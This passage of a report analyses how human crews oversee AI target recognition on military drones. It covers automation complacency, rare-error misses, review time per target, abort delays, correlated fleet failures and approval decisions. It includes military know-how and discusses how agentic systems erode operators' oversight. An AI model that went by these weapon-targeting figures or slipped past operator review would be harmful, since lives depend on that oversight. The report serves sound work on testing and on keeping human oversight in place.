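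The test stream should also include correct outputs that give the crew reason not to attack, such as a bus labelled "bus" on a road where intelligence has warned of an armoured column. Testers should report separately how often crews overrule these outputs, because a crew could have a low overall false rejection rate and still readily fire on vehicles the software has correctly identified as civilian.

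## How the catch rate changes as targeting is automated

A catch rate applies only to the crew, software version and pace for which it was measured. Suppose 10% of the drone's proposals are wrong and its crews catch 80% of those. The company then improves the recogniser until only 1% of proposals are wrong, and adds software that chooses the weapon and the order of attack. The army uses the time saved to go through five times as many targets. Even with the same training and screens, the crews will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than before.

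For decades, psychologists have studied the likely reasons that catch rates fall, mostly in laboratory experiments with civilian volunteers. Their work is a fair guide to which changes lower a catch rate, but not to how far a real crew's rate will fall.

### Steady reliability

People check a machine less carefully when it performs the same way hour after hour. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes a test of this with 24 adults at a simple flight simulator. The participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key. The researchers had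 told everyone that the software was not completely reliable.

One group used software that performed the same throughout, handling 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of the group and nine for the other half. For a second group, the software alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both groups performed about equally well at first. After 40 minutes, the second group was catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the software missed, while the first group's catch rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the first group improved but still did worse than the second.

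People did no worse with software that consistently caught 88% of malfunctions than with software that consistently caught 56%. Within that range, their performance suffered because the software's accuracy was constant, not because it was high.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people on a similar simulator. Again, after about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting the software's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both cases. An operator who flies the drone, answers the radio and checks its proposals is therefore probably more likely to miss errors than one who only checks proposals.

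These experiments are closer to the missing warning at Minab than to the harvester labelled "tank", because participants had to notice a fault that the software had failed to report. A drone crew has to decide on every proposal, which may keep it more alert. A good recogniser is also right far more often than 88% of the time. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could still matter at 99% or above, but they didn't test that. If they are right, crews whose recogniser works almost perfectly all summer could be badly prepared for the errors it makes when the first snow falls.

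### Rare errors

As the recogniser improves, crews also see fewer wrong proposals, and people often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs on a speckled background. A later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, so the catch rate fell from 93% to 70%.

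Even experienced people seem to miss things more often when those things are rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of work by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, readers of breast scans missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a setting where cancer was common.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's ability to distinguish them from non-targets hardly changed, but people needed much stronger evidence before reporting a target. The average shift in this threshold was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations. The researchers found no sign that professionals were less affected than novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so studies with weak results may have gone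 unpublished, and the true effect may be smaller.

A drone crew is looking for wrong proposals, which are rare, so a crew that needs stronger evidence to reject a proposal will approve more of them. If the test crew, with the same *d*′ of 2.34, raised its threshold for rejection until it caught 40% of errors instead of 80%, it would reject only two of 450 correct proposals instead of 30. A commander might welcome the change, because far fewer real tanks would escape and nobody would see the extra errors.

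The shift may be smaller in war than in the laboratory, because a drone crew may never learn what it hit. In many of these experiments, people learned after every picture whether they had been right, and Caruso and colleagues found a considerably larger shift in those experiments than in ones without feedback. In two recent tasks, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, rarity produced no clear shift unless people got feedback. But if a unit records every destroyed vehicle as a tank, the crew does get feedback, all of it indicating that approving was correct. None of the experiments here tested such one-sided feedback.

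The overall error rate can also hide errors that are much rarer than the rest. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about finding forbidden items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If targeting crews behave like these players, a crew that sees mislabelled tractors every day may get good at rejecting them and still approve the one mislabelled school it sees in a year.

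### Less for the crew to do

Automation also means that people watch software do a job they used to do themselves. In another part of the 1992 Navy study, Parasuraman and colleagues gave 24 young adults the steering, gauge and fuel tasks. For three groups of six, software took over one of the tasks for ten minutes at a time and occasionally had small faults, such as slow steering drift or a pump that switched off late. The researchers asked people to note these faults and report them afterwards. People reported half of the steering faults, 40% of the gauge faults and a quarter of the fuel faults.

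That is only a rough measure, because people had two other tasks to do and had to remember what they had seen. They also steered better when software handled the gauges or the fuel, and they showed no lasting loss of skill when they took their own task back. But they had watched the software for only ten minutes, which is very different from watching it for a year.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) looked for a general pattern in 18 experiments. It ranked each system by its degree of automation, which rises when software takes over a later stage of the work or does more within a stage. For the drone, software that sharpens the picture has a low degree of automation. The degree is higher if the software labels the tank, higher again if it recommends an attack, and higher still if it attacks unless the operator objects.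 As the degree rose, routine performance improved and people had less work, but they understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed.

The drawbacks of automation appear only when something goes wrong, so a test made up mainly of routine missions will make more automation look better. This is another reason to plant errors in crew tests, and to repeat those tests whenever software takes over another step, even if the recogniser stays the same.

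Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and that their behaviour is essentially unpredictable. The objection has some force for a targeting headquarters, where dozens of people use several databases and face an enemy. This is a good reason to test real crews with the full system, but not to assume that their catch rate will hold steady.

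Software agents carry out a series of steps and can pass work to one another, which can make their errors harder to catch. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that when agents adapt and delegate, operators understand less of what the system is doing and have less time to intervene. An operator asked to approve the final option may have no practical way to find out that an agent consulted the wrong database six steps earlier.

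Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and conclude that having an operator present does not establish that anyone is overseeing the system. They left how to measure that oversight to later research. They also point out that operators can only learn how far to rely on a system if its performance is stable enough to describe. A crew that learned an agent's weaknesses in March may know little about the same agent in June, after three months of stored memories have changed its behaviour.

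### Minutes per target

The number of targets limits how thoroughly people can check each one. If ten reviewers are on duty at every hour of the day, each working on a different target, together they have 10 × 24 × 60, or 14,400, minutes a day. The figure of ten is an assumption, since the number of reviewers in recent campaigns does not seem to be public.

| | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
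|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per target, even flow | 14.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Two reviewers per target, even flow | 7.2 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| One reviewer per target, half the day's targets within four hours | 4.8 minutes | 1.0 minute |

The last row gives the time available during the four busy hours. Meals, handovers and calls to headquarters would shorten all these times. Keeping ten people on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes at least 30 people.

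American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, matching the middle column. But planners had probably listed many of those targets long before the war. If the assumed ten reviewers spread 1,000 rechecks over the last two days before the war, they had nearly 29 minutes for each. That is enough time to look at a new image, if one is available. Reviews would be more rushed later, when crews find new targets during the fighting and have to review them the same day.

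Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, write that software such as the Maven Smart System helped the United States attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short period. They give no daily rate, so the column for 5,000 targets is hypothetical, not an estimate for Iran. They also write that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had earlier used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Even if software does most of the old cell's work, each of the 20 is responsible for about 100 times as many targets as each member of that cell was. Some of the people no longer needed may have been in a position to notice that a building had become a school.

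Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants, is the best-known case of supposedly hurried review. Early reports claimed people had only seconds to decide on each target it generated. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 article by Dwoskin, think this is probably wrong. They say Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders were willing to accept.

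The two accounts imply different remedies. If reviewers had only seconds for each target, more reviewers or fewer targets would help. If commanders chose to accept, for example, a one in ten chance that a person was not a combatant, about 10% of the targets would be wrong under that policy. A longer review would remove few of those errors unless reviewers had new information.

A shortage of reviewers alone would rarely force anyone to decide in seconds. At ten seconds per target, the ten reviewers assumed here could check 86,400 targets a day. When reviews are that short, the cause is more likely to be orders, habit or a sudden rush. An inspector can check for these by comparing the time reviewers had with the time they took.

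More time doesn't always produce more catches, either. Caruso and colleagues found no clear difference between searches limited to under six seconds, searches limited to eight to twelve seconds, and searches with no limit, although the tasks with tight limits may have been easier. Looking at the same blurred picture for another minute may not help much. Extra time helps mainly by letting a crew get new information, such as a picture from another angle or an answer from a nearby unit.

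### Fewer catches, but also fewer errors

A falling catch rate doesn't necessarily put people on the ground in more danger, because the number of wrong targets that get through also depends on how many errors the software makes.

| | Wrong proposals | Catch rate | Wrong targets that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recogniser, 1,000 targets | 100 (10%) | 80% | 20 (2%) |
| New recogniser, 1,000 targets | 10 (1%) | 40% | 6 (0.6%) |
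| New recogniser, 5,000 targets | 50 (1%) | 40% | 30 (0.6%) |

For the same 1,000 targets, the new recogniser is clearly better, although the crew catches only half as large a share of its errors. Even if the crew caught none, ten wrong targets would get through, instead of the old system's 20. In general, if crews catch 80% of an old system's errors, a new system with less than a fifth of the old error rate lets fewer errors through without review than the old one does with review.

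Attacking more targets can cancel this gain. If an army uses the new recogniser to attack 5,000 targets a day, 30 errors get through, ten more than before. The break-even point is about 3,300 targets a day. Above that, each attack is still less likely to be a mistake than before, but more people die by mistake. A programme that reports only the percentage of errors would record this as an improvement. A commander might argue that attacking more targets shortens the war, which is possible but needs its own evidence.

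The gain can also disappear when the software improves only on errors that people would have caught anyway. Suppose the old recogniser makes 100 errors. The crew catches the 80 easy ones, such as misidentifying a bus in bright sunshine, but misses the 20 hard ones, which come from outdated database entries. The company then fixes 70 of the easy errors, and the error rate falls from 10% to 3%. The crew is as careful as before, but it now catches only 10 of the 30 remaining errors, so its catch rate falls from 80% to 33%. The same 20 wrong targets still get through.

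The average rate of uncaught errors can also fall while the rate in one place rises. Suppose 1,000 proposals include ten errors, and eight of those are among the 100 proposals from one snowy town. If the crew catches 40% of errors both in the town and elsewhere, 4.8% of the town's proposals are errors that get through, compared with 0.6% across the whole campaign. With the old recogniser, both figures were 2%, assuming its errors were spread evenly. The crew might also catch a smaller share of the errors in the town, where the pictures are harder to read.

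When testers compare two versions of a system, they should therefore report the catch rate and also the expected number of wrong attacks per day at the planned pace, broken down by type of error and by place. They should also compare false rejections and missed targets.

### Training, practice and breaks

The usual official remedy is training. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed an American-led declaration on military AI that calls for personnel to understand a system's limits well enough to reduce automation bias. The evidence for training is mixed. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, though their training may not be the reason. But expertise gave no clear protection against rare errors. Participants in the 1992 experiments missed faults even after researchers warned them that the software would fail, and a lecture about automation bias is unlikely to do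 more than that warning did.

Practice with actual failures looks more promising. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's team tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including making them answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was interrupting long stretches of ordinary searching, without feedback, with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

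A drone unit could do something similar by starting every shift with 15 minutes of recorded missions in which half the proposals are wrong. This would probably also increase false rejections, since this kind of practice seems to move the crew's threshold without improving its discrimination. With the new recogniser and the test crew's *d*′, raising the catch rate from 40% to 80% would stop four more wrong attacks in every 1,000 proposals but make the crew reject about 61 more real tanks, or roughly 15 for each wrong attack stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the wrong attacks would hit, and a commander should make that choice openly instead of leaving it to the crews' habits.

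Another option is to insert known errors into the real stream of proposals. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 study, tests a version of this for ordinary visual search, while *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did no better than having two people read each scan. In a live targeting system, planted errors would also create a hazard that recorded missions avoid. The software would need to make it impossible to release a weapon against a planted target, and that safeguard would need testing too.

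Some misses may come from inattention rather than too high a threshold. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, another study from 2026, argues that people's thoughts drift more when there is rarely anything to find. If that holds for crews, shorter shifts would help more than stricter orders. Other misses are slips of the hand by people used to pressing the same button. An "undo" button that works for a few seconds before the approval takes effect is a simple protection against these slips.

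The 1993 result suggests giving the reviewer no other job during a shift. This requires more staff, but it removes the condition under which people stopped noticing failures. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes periodically handing the task back to people as an established way to prevent complacency. For example, crews could search one sector in ten without the recogniser. This would maintain their skill at finding tanks, and comparing their finds with the recogniser's would show which objects it had missed.

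### Changing what reviewers see

Kahn and colleagues, citing Romeo and Conti (2025), report that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. For targeting, independent verification means checking the proposal against information that did not go into it, such as recent imagery or a call to a unit that can see the building. This is the only remedy here that can expose an error shared by the database and the people who consult it. It takes time and access, so a headquarters that wants it must limit targets to the number its reviewers can check this way.

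Having reviewers judge the picture before they see the software's label requires fewer resources. The experiments on military advice had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how well this works. In the civilian data from Berger and colleagues, people who had answered first mostly kept their answers. In targeting, reviewers also know that the software flagged every picture they see, so they can guess that the hidden label is "tank". To prevent this, the stream would have to include plenty of objects that the software did not flag, which takes up review time.

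Displays of uncertainty help only if the numbers are right. The harvester's "98%" would make the crew more confident in a mistake. Explanations can also increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI, according to Kahn and colleagues. A programme should show a confidence score or an explanation only after crew tests establish that it improves *d*′ with that system.

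The evidence for adding a second reviewer, the traditional answer to human error, is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Searching in pairs did not help in experiments by Wolfe's team, and in data from Berger and colleagues, a second person lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. Adding a reviewer also halves the time each one can spend on a target, unless the unit hires more people. A second reviewer makes most sense when that person has a different source of information and enough authority to stop an attack that a colleague has approved.

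Finally, the software could send only doubtful cases to people. At 5,000 targets a day, the ten assumed reviewers have 2.9 minutes for each target. If the software passes on only the 500 most doubtful cases, they have 28.8 minutes for each. Errors may also be common enough among those 500 to keep the reviewers alert.

The result depends on how many of the software's errors are among the cases it marks as doubtful. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 targets are wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of errors when they see every case but 80% when they see only doubtful ones. If 40 of the 50 errors are among the doubtful cases, reviewers catch 32 and miss 18, compared with 30 missed under full review. If only 15 are among them, reviewers catch 12 and 38 get through. With these catch rates, reviewing only doubtful cases catches more errors than full review when those cases include more than half of the errors.

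Testers can measure that share before fielding, but they should expect it to fall in unfamiliar conditions, where the software may be wrong even when its confidence is high. Reviewers could also check a random sample of the confident cases. In the second example, 35 of the 4,500 confident cases are wrong, so 1,000 random checks over ten days would find about eight errors if reviewers recognised them all. Eight errors would be enough to warn the unit that its software is overconfident, but the warning would come too late for most of the unchecked targets.

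## When no person reviews each attack

A drone that flies out of radio range and attacks whatever it labels a tank sends no cases to a reviewer, not even doubtful ones. The catch rate for a single attack is therefore zero unless somebody is watching the weapon and can stop it before impact.

People still make choices that matter. A commander decides where the drone may search, for how long, for what class of target and when to launch it, and can hold back the next drone if the first goes wrong. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, objects that talk of a "human in the loop" ignores earlier decisions like these. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, likewise expected human control of autonomous weapons to work best when it covers the whole targeting process. But a choice made before launch applies to everything the drone will meet, including things nobody has seen yet, such as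 a tractor.

### What the tests have to prove instead

Suppose a commander will accept one wrong attack for every 100 targets the drone selects. If the recogniser is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, 1% of the selected targets are attacked wrongly. Without reviewers, the recogniser itself must be wrong no more than 1% of the time. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without an error, compared with 59 for a 5% limit.

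The size of the increase depends on how good the reviewers were.

| Reviewers' catch rate | Highest machine error rate that lets only 1% through | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 59 |
| 40% | 1.7% | 179 |
| No review | 1% | 299 |

A headquarters whose reviewers catch few errors gives up less by dropping them. It might do better to repair the review.

The table treats the catch rates as exact. The drone's crew test put the rate at 80%, but the true rate could be as low as 66%, and then 1.7% of the targets would be wrong attacks that crews failed to catch. Without the review, testers no longer need the crew test, but they need 240 more trials of the machine, and a live flight costs far more than a recorded mission. The army also stops losing the correct targets that crews overrule, which were 30 out of 450 in the drone's test.

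Reviewers can also stop an attack when the recogniser has correctly identified a tank but its crew is surrendering or a full bus has stopped beside it. Test flights over parked tanks include no such cases, so testers have to stage them and count each attack as an error.

Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked Hegseth what would offset the risks if the new version of the American autonomy directive shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. If it weakened both safeguards, testers would have to prove more in less time.

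### Attacks before anyone can stop them

An operator who can't review each attack may still be able to stop a series of them. Suppose 20 drones are in the air, each attacks every 30 seconds, and it takes five minutes to stop them once something goes wrong. Each drone makes ten attacks in that time, for a total of 200. If a shared fault misdirects one attack in ten, 20 attacks hit the wrong target.

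In general, the number of wrong attacks is the number of weapons, times the number of attacks each makes before it is aborted, times the share of attacks that are wrong. The number of attacks each weapon makes is the abort time divided by the time between attacks. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do before people can correct it. This harm also depends on the size of the warhead, the amount of ammunition and how far the weapon can travel. A commander can change several of these factors before launch.

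| Change | Attacks before the stop | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20 |
| Cut the abort time to 2.5 minutes | 100 | 10 |
| Fly only five drones at once | 50 | 5 |
| Load each drone for only two attacks | 40 | 4 |

The abort time starts with the first wrong attack, so it includes the time somebody takes to notice. At 40 attacks a minute, one supervisor can't check them all. If the supervisor checks the video of one attack in ten and always recognises a wrong one, the supervisor will first find one after two and a half minutes on average. By then the drones will have made 100 attacks, and the order to stop still has to reach them.

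The supervisor also needs a rule, set before launch, for how many wrong attacks justify a stop. If one is enough, the supervisor will needlessly stop a fleet that is working as expected, with 1% of its attacks wrong, about every 25 minutes. That seems a minor drawback. If nobody can recognise a wrong attack on the video, no rule will help, and the drones will keep attacking until they run out of ammunition.

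Americans for Responsible Innovation propose a law that would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive this minimum, and it would not apply to defences that have to react faster. Five seconds might be enough to stop an attack on something that is obviously a bus, but it isn't enough for a crew that needs 45 seconds to zoom in and call headquarters. A programme that adopts such a minimum should therefore measure how many errors its crews catch in that time.

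### When the link fails

An order to stop affects only the drones that receive it. An enemy may jam the radio while setting out decoys, so that errors become more common when nobody can intervene. Suppose each of the 20 drones has enough ammunition for 30 attacks, and jamming cuts off half of them before the order goes out. The ten that receive the order stop after 100 attacks between them. The other ten make 300, for a total of 400 attacks, 40 of them on wrong targets.

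Designers can reverse the signal, so that a drone attacks only while it keeps receiving permission. If each permission lasts one minute, a drone that loses its link just after renewing it can make at most two more attacks. But the enemy can then disarm the whole fleet with a jammer. A compromise is to let a drone without a link finish attacking a target an operator has already picked, but not choose a new one.

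Some forces in Ukraine may already have used drones that attacked without human review. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a report from June 2026 that ten Ukrainian drones lost their communications link, then identified and attacked targets on their own, killing Russian soldiers. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found cameras and an Nvidia chip in it but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself.

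The first account comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, and the second is an inference from wreckage. Neither includes a count of correct and mistaken attacks, so they are evidence that such weapons may be in use, but they don't show how well the weapons work.

### The same error in every weapon

The abort example assumed that all the drones share a fault, which is normal for software. Drones with the same recogniser will give the same label to the same picture, so if one mislabels a harvester as a tank from a certain angle, all 20 will make the same mistake from that angle.

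Scharre argues that differences between people are a safeguard, because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. This holds for soldiers who each judge from what they can see, but less so for reviewers who all consult one database, as the Minab strike suggests.

An average error rate hides the danger that many attacks will go wrong at once. Suppose two fleets each make 1,000 attacks a day, and 1% of each fleet's attacks are wrong over the long run. In the first fleet the errors are unrelated, so about ten attacks go wrong every day. The second fleet is an extreme case. A shared fault makes all 1,000 of its attacks wrong on one day in 100, perhaps the day of the first snow, and the fleet makes no errors on the other 99 days.

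The usual test would probably miss the second fleet's fault. If testers made 299 flights over ten days, there would be a 90% chance that none of those days was bad, in which case the fleet would pass without an error. They would need flights on 299 independent days to rule out such a fault at 95% confidence.

Conventional software can fail in this way too. On the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, all the computer systems on eight aircraft shut down as they crossed the international date line, according to Scharre. Testers knew about the line but hadn't found out what the software would do when the aircraft crossed it.

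An army could reduce this risk by equipping each half of its fleet with a recogniser from a different developer, so that a fault in one would affect only half the fleet. It would then have to test both recognisers. If the developers had trained them on the same summer pictures, both halves might still fail together.

### The case for unreviewed attack

Missile defence gives the clearest reason to do without review. Suppose four missiles appear 15 kilometres from a ship, flying at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 50 seconds, so an operator who needs 20 seconds to check each one can check only two.

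After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, new rules required US Army crews to get specific authorisation from Air Force controllers before firing. The Army psychologist John Hawley, cited by Bode and Watts, judged that this decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave so little time to get authorisation.

Jamming is the second reason to let drones attack without a person's review. A drone that needs an operator's approval can't attack once jamming cuts the link between them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants legal limits on autonomous weapons, calls this the strongest operational case for them.

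The third is that people make terrible mistakes. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and stays calm, when real soldiers are frightened, tired and biased. Heller expects machines to eventually comply with the laws of war better than people do, and would have people certify weapons rather than control each attack. NSCAI, a US commission on AI and national security, wrote more cautiously that autonomous weapons could reduce accidental attacks and civilian casualties "if properly designed, tested, and used".

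Heller also replies to the objection that a machine should not decide to kill, arguing that the machine decides nothing because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it. That describes a weapon with hand-written rules fairly well. With a trained recogniser, a person has chosen "tanks" as the target, but nobody wrote or approved a rule that counts a harvester as a tank.

### The case against

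A trained recogniser can fail unpredictably outside its tested conditions, and without a reviewer the first sign of failure may be a mistaken attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that losing the link to jamming is an argument both for and against autonomy, because it also removes the chance to recall the weapon.

When no person reviews an attack, also, no one checks whether it suits the situation, and better target recognition wouldn't solve this. Scharre gives the example of an armed drone on patrol during a crisis, which might correctly identify an enemy radar and destroy it when no commander wanted to start a war.

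Human error also doesn't prove that machines should make these decisions. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 and still argues for human judgment.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. At a UN conference in November 2026, states gave experts two years to develop an international instrument but did not decide whether it will be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026).

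The objection Heller finds most persuasive is that weapons that spare soldiers and civilians make it easier for democracies to go to war. Testing a weapon could not measure that effect.

### What the two sides disagree about

Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but his main worry is the worst case, in which a whole fleet fails together. Heller's argument is about how well soldiers and machines usually perform, so both could be right about the same weapon.

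People also disagree about how well tests can predict a weapon's error rate. If they can do so accurately, certifying the weapon before launch can replace much of the human review of each attack. To find out, testers would need to compare machines and human crews on the same missions and report how much each one's errors vary from day to day. No public comparison like this seems to exist for weapons that find and attack vehicles on land.

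### The record of automatic air defence

Air defence offers the closest thing to service experience, and its record is less reassuring than its supporters suggest. Bode and Watts count 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of which hit friendly aircraft. The US Army called that 18% rate unacceptable. With only 11 engagements, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

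Coalition aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns come to about one in every 20,000 sorties. A test report should give both this rate, which would help a pilot decide whether to fly, and the 18%, which would help a commander decide whether to trust the system's choice of target.

Patriot fired without an order only at the F/A-18, so not all of these cases are examples of unreviewed attack. In a third incident, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery in response.

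In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. The operator couldn't reach superiors for authorisation and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether the system was in automatic mode. But an Iranian commander said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. The two fly so differently that the software would probably not have confused them. If the operator did make that mistake, a person reviewed this attack, and a ten-second review may be of little use.

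Claims of success need checking as well. According to official figures from the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel. An independent report for Congress put the figure below 9%. Part of the difference arose because officials counted an interception whenever a Patriot missile exploded within lethal range of a Scud, whether or not the Scud was destroyed. According to Bode and Watts, the publicised success helped lead to the use of automatic mode again in 2003.

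This record supports automatic fire at fast missiles when a person has no time to decide. It is much less useful for judging a drone that searches farmland for vehicles to attack, because engineers can usually trace an error in Patriot's hand-written rules afterwards, and even a busy sky contains fewer kinds of object than a village.

### Limits on area, time and target

A commander can partly make up for the lack of review by restricting the weapon. The Department of Defense directive requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If they cannot, they must stop or ask the operator for input. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes judging human control by time, geography and discernment.

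How much a limit helps depends on what it changes. Suppose a drone recognises 90% of tanks, mislabels 2% of other vehicles as tanks and attacks everything it labels a tank. The stricter target rule in the last row accepts fewer tanks (60%) but also far fewer other vehicles (0.2%).

| Limit | Tanks met | Other vehicles met | Right attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 200 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
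| Half the search time | 5 | 100 | 4.5 | 2 | 31% |
| An area with little traffic | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Stricter target rule | 10 | 200 | 6 | 0.4 | 6% |

Halving the search time halves the number of both wrong and right attacks, so each attack is as likely to be a mistake as before. Choosing an emptier area or a stricter rule makes each attack less likely to be a mistake. In this example, the choice of area has the largest effect, but only if the commander is right about the traffic there.

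Limiting how long a weapon can fly helps keep the commander's judgement about the target area accurate. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator launches it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, and its operator needs to know only roughly where radars may be. A bus travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 3 kilometres during a HARM's flight and 100 kilometres during a Harpy's. An area that was empty at launch may therefore be full of people by the time a Harpy attacks.

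Limiting what a weapon can target can prevent whole groups of mistakes. A weapon that attacks only sources of radar signals won't mistake a tractor for a target, but it may still attack a friendly radar, or an enemy one beside a block of flats. The HARM's operator can consider what stands near the radar before launch, while the Harpy's operator can only judge the area as a whole. Limits on the target also don't protect a tank crew that surrenders inside the permitted area.

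The limits on where and when the drone may attack are easier to test than the recogniser, because engineers write them as explicit rules. Testers can feed the drone false satellite positions, restart its computer in flight or stop its clock, and see whether it still stops attacking at the boundary and at the deadline. They also need to measure how accurately it estimates its position when satellite navigation fails. If the estimate drifts by 2% of the distance flown, it may be 400 metres off after 20 kilometres, and planners should draw the boundary at least that far from the nearest village.

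## Deciding whether to field, and on what conditions

Limits on where, when and what a weapon may attack bind a unit only after someone with authority orders them. For the drone, an official gives that order when deciding whether units get it at all. The official has an assurance case and incomplete test reports to go on, and usually a commander wants the drone immediately.

The official should first settle which claims the evidence supports. The drone's test supports a limit of about 3.9% wrong attacks, not the 3% in its assurance case. The official can accept the weaker claim or order a longer test, but shouldn't sign the 3% claim just because the observed rate was 2.3%.

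Next, somebody has to accept the risks that remain. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons refers to Military Standard 882E, which ranks hazards by how severe and how likely they are. Under American acquisition rules, a programme manager may accept the lower risks, but only the service's top acquisition official may accept the highest. A fault that can kill people and will probably occur several times in a system's life belongs in the highest risk class. Whoever accepts that risk should also have the power to withdraw the drone.

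### Refuse, restrict, stage or set an expiry date

Refusing to field a system makes sense when a failure would be grave and nobody would notice it in time. But refusal leaves units with what they already have, so the official needs to know how well that works. If crews with ordinary cameras pick a wrong target in 5% of attacks, refusing a drone that does so in 2.3% would lead to more mistakes for the same number of attacks.

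Fielding a system in a narrower operating envelope makes sense when its test results are good in some conditions but poor or missing in others. The unit then has to give up some targets, and crews in trouble will be tempted to use the system outside the envelope.

When the main doubt is about faults that no test range would reveal, the official can field the drone in stages, though the first stage still exposes real people to an unproven weapon. If the true error rate is 10%, a first stage of 60 attacks would include about six wrong ones, while 1,000 attacks made before checking would include about 100.

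An expiry date suits an approval based on evidence that will go out of date. Somebody then has to argue for keeping the weapon, whereas without an expiry date somebody has to notice that the tests no longer apply and argue for withdrawing a weapon that units rely on. Officials may still renew the approval out of habit, so the record should name the new evidence that a renewal requires.

The Pentagon already uses some of these choices for weapons that shoot down drones. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Operators can then use a system while others finish the longer-term paperwork.

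### A decision record for the drone

The record below covers the version that needs an operator's approval for each attack. The official has chosen a narrow envelope, a small first stage and an expiry date.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Recogniser version 1.0, on the drone and processor used in the tests |
| Supported claim | By day over open country, fewer than 4 in 100 approved attacks are aimed at something other than a tank (95% confidence) |
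| Unsupported claims | Fewer than 3 in 100; any error rate for snow, fog, night or towns |
| Remaining risks | Crews caught 80% of errors, but the true figure could be 66%; they had a minute per proposal; testers planted no outdated database entries |
| Not measured | How often the same crews choose wrong targets without the recogniser |
| Conditions | No more than one proposal a minute for each crew; no use in snow, in fog or near civilian traffic; an analyst compares every site with recent imagery |
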